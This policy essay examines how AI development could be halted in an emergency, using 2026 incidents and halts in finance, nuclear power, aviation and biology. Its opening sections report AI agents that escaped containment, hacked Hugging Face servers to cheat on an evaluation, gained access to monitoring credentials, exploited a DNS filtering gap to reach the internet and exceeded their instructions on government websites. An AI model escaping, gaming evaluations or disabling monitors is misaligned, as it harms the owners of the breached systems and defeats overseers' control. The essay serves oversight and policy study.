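OpenAI's stops began with accidents in its own research. On 20 July it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A day later it disclosed the much more serious Hugging Face breach. Its models had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

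OpenAI's technical report later showed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

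The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Nobody has reported that the agents used these credentials to hide, but a model that could disable a monitor could also prevent the alarm meant to stop it.

In response, OpenAI first paused model runs on its research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. Before the pause, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and inference with tools had gone unmonitored.

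### The first training pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The pause lasted two weeks, which OpenAI used to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring.

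OpenAI paused the work because of the breach and because Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, a possibility OpenAI recognised on 7 August. After the two weeks, the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. Many other Astra jobs also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

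A company could therefore stop the riskiest work and continue the research that might make it safer, as Gan's model of a productive halt requires. OpenAI says the new security measures came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research, but gave no figures.

Anthropic did not join the pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. This was reasonable if Anthropic's safeguards were better, but outsiders had only the two companies' own accounts to compare.

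### The September escape

On 20 September a research model escaped again, this time during training. Its task involved searching the web, and OpenAI had tried to limit it to an offline copy. The model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. It used this to reach a public chatbot and ask for help with a research question.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff were about two hours late.

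OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it but did not stop it. OpenAI ended the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

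It is unclear when the wider pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, says that OpenAI decided on it hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. TechSpot says only that OpenAI announced the pause then. If Condon is right, OpenAI took five days to extend the stop from one run to the rest, and the wider pause lasted less than a week.

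OpenAI set two conditions for restarting: confirming that it had closed the gap, and running further tests in which people tried to break the system. It judged for itself whether it had met them. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, because it planned to train a new one from scratch with better alignment.

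### A faster stop, and more reviews

OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline and built a system for stopping jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including its attempts during reinforcement learning. Once somebody decides to stop or pause a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. This would avoid a repeat of September, when a failed shutdown left the run going, but a fault in Control Room could now interrupt a lot of harmless research.

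Control Room suits reinforcement learning particularly well, because a model that cannot produce output has no new attempts to learn from. Cutting off a model's output would not necessarily stop pretraining, which mostly uses existing text. Engineers would have to end a pretraining job in the ordinary way.

The company has also added checks before work can continue. On 28 September it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants these to become full safety cases, but concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

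In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessments could give the public a better account of the next accident, but they are much weaker than giving an outsider the authority to stop a run.

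### Where the time went

Anthropic's withdrawal took hours from decision to effect, and OpenAI's new system takes seconds. Much can also go wrong before and after the decision. In the September escape, the first alert took up to 15 minutes, the failed shutdown added hours, and the wider pause may have taken days to agree. A government would need to rehearse the whole sequence, including who answers the alert at night and what they do if the automatic stop fails.

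News of an incident can take even longer to reach a government. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, but that the authorities did not hear about it until September. Even a government with a perfect stop mechanism could not have used it in response during those three months, so faster reporting would have helped more than a quicker way to stop the work.

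Authority to stop work was also uneven. OpenAI could stop any of its own training without asking anyone, but had no power over a rival. The Commerce Department could make a company cut off foreign users, but its letter did not order Anthropic to stop training new models. The September pause did not lead to a wider government order. That week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

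### Why these stops were easier than a real halt

Each stop involved one company that complied. OpenAI had no reason to evade pauses it had chosen, and could have lifted them at any time. Anthropic disputed the order it received, but anyone could easily see that it had withdrawn two public models. A developer that secretly continued training would be much harder to catch, and none of these cases tested chip registers, inspections or foreign governments' promises.

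They were also too short to show how much a halt harms a developer that stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI says its 11-day pause of training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post. That is plausible, but such a short pause is probably a poor guide to the effects of a long one. If a rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by less than 10% in 11 days but almost fourfold in six months.

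## What do emergency halts in other industries show?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted at most a few weeks and involved one company. In other industries, people have stopped whole markets, fleets and lines of research, sometimes for years.

| What stopped | Prepared beforehand | What set it off | Time to take effect | Cost of a false alarm | How activity restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share trading | Rules, software, regular tests | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Seconds | 15 minutes of trading, or the rest of the day | Auctions at a set time |
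| A nuclear reactor | Control rods, backup cooling | Instruments or an operator | Seconds | Lost electricity, often for a day or more | The operator finds the cause and restarts |
| Nuclear plants, by order | Legal power | The regulator's judgement | 36 hours to 30 days in two cases | Months of dearer electricity | The regulator approves |
| US flights, 2001 | Air traffic control | An official's judgement | 2.5 hours | Days without flights | The government reopens in stages |
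| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Legal power | Two crashes | Three days after the second crash | Idle aircraft | Each country approves a redesign |
| Some gene-splicing, 1974 | Nothing | Scientists' own worries | As scientists heard of it | Delayed research | A conference agrees safety rules |
| Some virus research, 2014 | Control of grants | Laboratory accidents | At once for new grants | Delayed research | A new review process |

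### Stock exchanges

A circuit breaker suspends trading when prices fall too far in a day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Today, if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings a second stop, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The breaker tripped four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. According to the exchanges' own study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened on 16 March. Software sent out halt messages for more than 9,000 securities. Staff from exchanges and regulators had seen warning signs in overnight prices and were already on a conference call. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended.

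Coordination between markets worked less well because the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had no automatic connection to the circuit breaker. Its staff stopped trading manually when they heard the announcement on the call, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

The exchanges rehearse halts four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, they found they had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure before anyone needed it.

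The Working Group concluded that the March halts calmed the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was less sure in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed, and prices normally settle as the day goes on. The SEC found no apparent harm and made the rules permanent. It also required regular tests and a report within six months of any halt.

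Regulators have had to reset the thresholds for market-wide trading halts several times. The 1988 rule used falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls equaled only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the numbers, but in October 1997 trading still halted twice in one day on falls that the industry thought too small to justify it. They then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, and a 9% crash in 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt. The present levels date from 2012. A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated, probably much faster.

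South Korea's stock market circuit breaker first trips when the KOSPI index falls 8%, stopping trading for 20 minutes before a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 it tripped for at least the tenth time that year. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that traders feared the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. An order to halt frontier training would probably alarm investors far more, so a government planning one should expect stock trading to stop too.

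### China's four-day scheme and the magnet effect

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect," its spokesman said, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

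Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). An investor who needs to sell a large holding would normally spread the sales over time. If trading may soon stop, the investor sells early to avoid being stuck with the shares. When many investors do this, prices fall further and the halt becomes more likely.

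*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. Near the threshold, buyers demand a lower price because they may be unable to resell, which pushes the market closer to the halt. The researchers then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices neared the breaker, they swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts.

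Studies of China's circuit breaker disagree about the details. Jian, Zhu and colleagues found in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that sudden price jumps became more likely as the market neared the level that triggers a halt, but neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose. Nearing the same levels had no such effect in a period without the breaker, so the breaker is a likely cause. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts made the market more volatile and slower to adjust to news.

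Other evidence suggests that traders hold back as a halt approaches. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as an interruption approached. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders also held back before the American halts of March 2020. The federation has an interest in that finding, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reports fairly good results from the halts. Prices were more volatile just after reopening, but investors bought more of the worst-hit shares.

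The most likely explanation is that a halt causes panic when its threshold is close to normal price swings and the closure it triggers is long. China's scheme had both faults. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen draws a similar lesson about tight thresholds and says regulators should look for direct signs of a broken market instead of relying on price alone. He doubts that the American halts of 2020 were necessary.

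AI developers could react to an approaching halt in the same way, and they might have months to do so while a legislature debated. They could start a large run early, buy more chips, or publish model weights while it was still legal. A halt law could reduce the reward for rushing by covering runs already under way. Developers would also have less to fear from each alarm if it triggered a short halt that officials could extend, rather than a year-long ban.

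### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a *Scram* as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by quickly inserting control rods. The rods absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction within seconds. Instruments can trigger a Scram when a reading leaves the safe range, and an operator can trigger one by hand. A false alarm costs the plant some electricity sales, so engineers can set the instruments cautiously.

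A reactor is still dangerous after it stops because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of what the reactor produced at full power. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* lists a backup water supply for removing this heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but a tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and all three melted down.

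The NRC can also order whole plants to close. According to an NRC letter, on 13 March 1979 it ordered five plants in the eastern United States to shut down because their pipes might not survive an earthquake. The plants' engineers had used faulty design software. NRC staff had reviewed the first new calculations over just four days, and thought it prudent to assume the worst until someone had rechecked all the important pipes.

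The closures removed 4,107 megawatts of generating capacity and threatened to raise electricity bills. The regulator was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety decisions, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979). Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calculates that the order raised American oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day during the Iranian oil crisis. That estimate is probably high, since it is roughly what oil-fired plants would burn to replace all five, but the closures were still costly. A law on halting AI would have to specify whether officials may weigh such effects. Ignoring them makes lobbying harder, but it could also lead to halts that do more harm than good.

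In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to close within 30 days so that inspectors could look for cracked cooling pipes. The operators had turned down repeated requests to close them voluntarily, according to an anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that a restart can take far longer than a stop. On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987)). According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the order took effect when the NRC issued it, so the owner could not keep the reactor running while it contested the order.

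The plant stayed closed for two years. The commissioners then voted 3–0 to let it restart, with a checklist to complete before it returned to full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the GAO, Congress's audit office, judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but found that the agency had no criteria for what it or a plant's operator must do after a shutdown. The NRC had approved a repair plan, inspected the plant and held public meetings without a standard procedure.

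### Aircraft

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At about 9:45 a.m., an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, the FAA's command centre under Sliney ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States, about 4,500, to land at the nearest suitable airport. By about 12:15 p.m., controllers had cleared the sky of all but exempt flights, such as military, police and medical ones.

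Nobody had rehearsed the emergency halt to US air traffic on 11 September 2001. Military exercises in the early 1960s had grounded civilian flights across North America for up to 12 hours, but airlines knew the dates in advance. The improvised order worked because controllers could already see the aircraft on radar and speak to the pilots, who had every reason to obey. The planes also needed places to land, and Canada took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States. Airlines began flying again on 13 September under new security rules, but restrictions on private aircraft lasted longer.

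The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was slower and less united. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying, although its analysis suggested the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA still called the MAX safe to fly on 11 March and grounded it only on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the crashes. By then, most other countries that used the aircraft had acted, even though the FAA, as the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, knew the most about it.

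Countries also let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service at different times. The FAA approved new flight-control software and pilot training in November 2020, and the EU gave its approval two months later. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the plane only in January 2023. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

Airlines could not secretly fly a grounded MAX, so compliance was easy to check. But the orders covered flying, not manufacturing, and Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020, when it had about 400 in storage. A ban on releasing AI models would similarly let companies keep building them. The result would be worse because, unlike an aircraft in storage, an unreleased model can still be used by the company that trained it.

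### Biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The letter urged caution about adding other animal genes but did not ask scientists to postpone that work.

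The scientists had no means of enforcing this, but by most accounts researchers complied. The field was small, few people had products to sell, and the letter had already called for a conference to decide what to do next. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose safety precautions matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within three years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

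Compliance became harder when the stakes rose. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone an insulin gene, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again.

The US government had more control over virus research in 2014 because it funded much of the work. That October, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. Some of the exempted projects aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs.

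The funding halt let laboratories without federal money carry on. Its wording also required officials to predict an experiment's result. The NIH let one grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, continue making hybrid bat coronaviruses, provided that it stopped work and reported any virus that grew more than ten times better than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Officials judging whether a training run will produce a dangerous model would also have to predict a result, and might depend just as heavily on the developer's reports.

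The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one before funding them. In 2025, President Trump ordered another stop to funding for dangerous research of this kind.

### How similar is frontier AI?

| Activity | Can outsiders see it? | Do rivals gain by continuing? | Is stopping safe? | Did anyone rehearse the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Yes | Hardly, since all US exchanges stop | Yes, though investors cannot sell | Yes |
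| Reactors | Yes | A little, by selling more power | Only with cooling | Yes for a scram |
| Flights in 2001 | Yes | No, since all airlines stop | Only after landing | Not recently |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, airlines and makers of other aircraft | Yes | No |
| Gene-splicing | Barely | Yes, in scientific credit | Yes | No |
| Virus research | Partly, through grants | Yes, in other countries | Yes, but it can delay medicines | No |
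| Frontier training | Large sites, but not what the chips compute | Yes, greatly | Yes | Not by governments |

Training is easier to stop safely than a reactor, because developers save copies of the model as they go. Stopping inference is more like stopping an aircraft in flight, because hospitals and businesses that rely on it may need time to switch to something else. A halt that includes inference should therefore give them a fallback.

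Trading halts and the 2001 airspace closure are poor guides to the politics of halting AI, because everyone covered had to stop at once and no trader or airline could gain a lasting lead by cheating. The 737 MAX grounding and the pause in virus research are closer matches, because other companies or countries could benefit from continuing. Small training runs resemble the gene-splicing experiments of 1974, which outsiders could hardly see, but AI involves much more money.

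### What do several cases support?

Every authority that ordered a halt already knew whom to stop. Exchanges had a list of every share, controllers could speak to pilots, and the NRC and NIH knew their licence holders and grantees. The 2001 airspace closure worked without a recent rehearsal, but it could hardly have worked without radar and radio. For AI, this supports building a chip register and an up-to-date list of people to call at each developer and data centre before investing in faster switches.

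Companies with a lot to lose tended to wait for an order before stopping. The reactor operators reportedly did so in 1983, and the largest American airlines flying the MAX did so in 2019. Berg's colleagues stopped without an order, but they gave up experiments rather than large revenues. AI developers are more like the airlines, which is a reason to want clear legal powers to order a halt instead of relying on promises.

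Halts also lasted a long time when officials had not settled the conditions for ending them. Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years, American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, and the virus-funding pause lasted more than three years. The gene-splicing moratorium, which came with a plan for a conference, lasted about seven months. The difference is partly that some problems take longer to fix, but the NRC's lack of criteria and the long search for a way to review virus research suggest that planning would have helped. AI law has the same weakness. Perez found that existing stop rules do not fully specify when a system may resume.

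Rules written with little experience to draw on usually needed correction. American regulators both raised and lowered the thresholds for halting trading, and the NIH relaxed its early limits on recombinant DNA research. A halt law should therefore set dates for reviewing its thresholds and require a public report after each halt.

No authority could impose its decisions on other countries. The virus pause did not bind foreign laboratories, and the FAA could not make China accept the repaired MAX. China could ground the aircraft in its own airspace without American help, but it has no similar way to stop an AI training run in Texas.

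## Could a prepared halt act before a fast takeoff?

A government could have a complete chip register, a tested stop mechanism and a clear law, and still order a halt too late, because AI could become much more dangerous while officials decide what to do. The FAA took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, but the aircraft did not become more dangerous in that time. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, each advance speeds up the next. The result could be a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far greater capability within months, weeks or less.

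The objection also weakens the argument from option value, because in a fast takeoff the decisive evidence might arrive together with the danger.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

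The artificial workforce could be very large. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ fragments of text a day, and models attempting a day's worth of AI research have produced about 500,000 fragments each. At that rate, the chips could run about 20 million artificial researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

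*Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to manufacture more of them. The two hardware loops depend on factories, so they would take longer and outsiders would be more likely to notice them. The software loop can run inside existing data centres, which makes it the hardest to halt in time.

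Several things could slow the software loop:

- Diminishing returns: researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work.
- Compute for experiments: millions of artificial researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. But researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small tests.
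- Training time: a frontier run can take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model they already have.
- Work that AI cannot do: if AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast.

Economists measure diminishing returns with r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the error ranges for two of them extend below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly too.

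With the average of these estimates and no other bottleneck, their model implies:

Months after full automation = 19 × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the pace of progress as a multiple of today's. The pace doubles after about nine and a half months, reaches five times today's after 15 months, and reaches ten times after 17, when a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula gives an infinite pace after 19 months, which is impossible, so it describes the start of a takeoff better than the end.

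Davidson's own forecast was more moderate. In March 2025 he thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, though he considered ten years' worth possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

### How near is it?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a six-step scale. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from general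 instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the speed directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include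 other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to support a date.

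Staff productivity figures don't settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to convert them into overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets Anthropic as saying that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace of progress, while Redwood's own guess is five times. The productivity figures are also unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

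Expert opinion is divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. But the sample was not random, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate the rapid changes of 2026. The interviews are more useful for understanding the participants' reasons than for judging how likely a takeoff is.

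Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on the question expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally. If they are right, the public may not see a takeoff begin. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could reveal one, including how a company divides its compute, how its researchers spend their time, and what AI systems may do without approval, but it reports no results. It also warns that benchmarks miss the long, ambiguous projects that make up much real research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

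### How long would a halt take?

A halt has six steps. Somebody notices a warning sign, confirms it, decides to act and transmits the order. Developers then comply, and inspectors verify that they have. The table shows a quick and a slow example of each step, and a plausible middle case in which the whole process takes ten weeks.

| Step | Quick example | Ten-week process | Slow example |
|---|---|---|---|
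| Notice | 15 minutes (OpenAI's monitor, September 2026) | 15 days (reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act) | About 3 months (OpenAI agent on an Australian government portal) |
| Confirm | 4 days (NRC review, 1979) | 5 weeks (assumed) | 11 weeks (METR at Anthropic) |
| Decide | About an hour (US airspace, 2001) | 1 week (assumed) | 18 months (start of most SAFE AI Act measures) |
| Transmit | Seconds (US stock exchanges, 2020) | 1 day (assumed) | About a week (chip licences running out) |
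| Comply | 35 seconds (OpenAI's stop system) | 2 days (Peach Bottom had 36 hours) | 30 days (reactor closures, 1983) |
| Verify | 1 day (MIRI's target for the largest clusters) | 10 days (MIRI's target for clusters above 1,000 H100s) | 2 years (MIRI's target for the smallest clusters) |

At ten times today's pace, developers would make 100 weeks of progress, or about two years' worth, in ten weeks. Those who obeyed the order would stop after 60 days, with about 20 months of progress, while those who evaded it would make the full two years' worth. These figures assume a constant pace, but it might still be rising.

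The quick examples add up to about five days, during which AI development would make seven weeks of progress. But no authority has managed all six in the same emergency, and MIRI's one-day target assumes that inspectors have already prepared.

Making transmission and compliance instant would cut only three days from the ten weeks, while confirmation takes half of that time. METR had to work without unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Evaluators already inside a company could start much sooner, and Anthropic plans to embed some from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

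Outsiders can also take a long time to learn that a company may have passed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The delay probably did no harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed little catastrophic risk. But if AI progress were ten times faster, a delay of 16 weeks would span about three years of progress at today's pace.

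Developers could make two years of research progress without having a finished model two years more advanced, because large training runs take months. A halt could therefore stop them from using some new methods in a full-size model. But the methods would still exist when the halt ended, and AI agents could keep finding more unless the halt covered automated research as well as training. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments work with companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research jobs.

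### Acting on earlier signs

Governments could gain time by using the automation of AI research as the trigger for a halt, instead of waiting for a dangerous model. By the formula above, a ten-week process lets through about five months' worth of progress at today's pace if it begins when the pace has doubled, compared with about two years' worth if it begins when the pace is ten times today's.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible threshold. It defines a company as having automated most of its research once giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The authors, who include researchers at Chinese universities, call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. A regulator could still adapt this one as a trigger, because a company can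 estimate the productivity loss before anything goes wrong.

The main difficulty is measurement. If a law required action when the pace doubled, METR's range for Anthropic would be too wide to show whether the company had crossed the limit, since it runs from barely any acceleration to well over double. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published figures on automation without proposing the levels at which limits would apply. Some of Field's participants also objected that precise red lines tend to stop matching the danger they are meant to capture.

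Acting on earlier signs also means more false alarms, so the first response should be milder than a halt, such as sending in more evaluators or forbidding the company to hand further research to AI. This approach is most useful at two or three times today's pace, when there are still months to find out more.

### Deciding in advance

A legislature could require a named official to order a halt once certain evidence exists, and leave the arguments for afterwards. By itself, this would save only the week that the ten-week process allows for a decision. It would save much more if the law also allowed a halt on weaker evidence. If officials could act on a four-day review of an AI company, as the NRC did with five nuclear plants in 1979, the whole process would take about 32 days.

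At ten times today's pace, that still allows more than ten months of progress. Deciding in advance helps if a takeoff lasts months, but only if somebody notices it promptly. A fixed rule may also turn out to be wrong. One of Field's participants summarized the trade-off by calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Chan, Winter and colleagues also want governments to use AI to speed up their own work. AI could help officials read a company's records faster, but they would need good reason to trust it before relying on it to decide whether another AI system was dangerous.

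### Requiring permission to continue

In the ten-week process, development continues while officials deliberate. Under a permission rule, developers must instead wait for officials to approve the next step. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider such conditions for continued development. Expiring chip licences could enforce a similar rule in hardware.

A permit should cover a particular model or amount of compute rather than a period of time. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a company with a 30-day permit could make as much progress before the next review as it would in ten months today.

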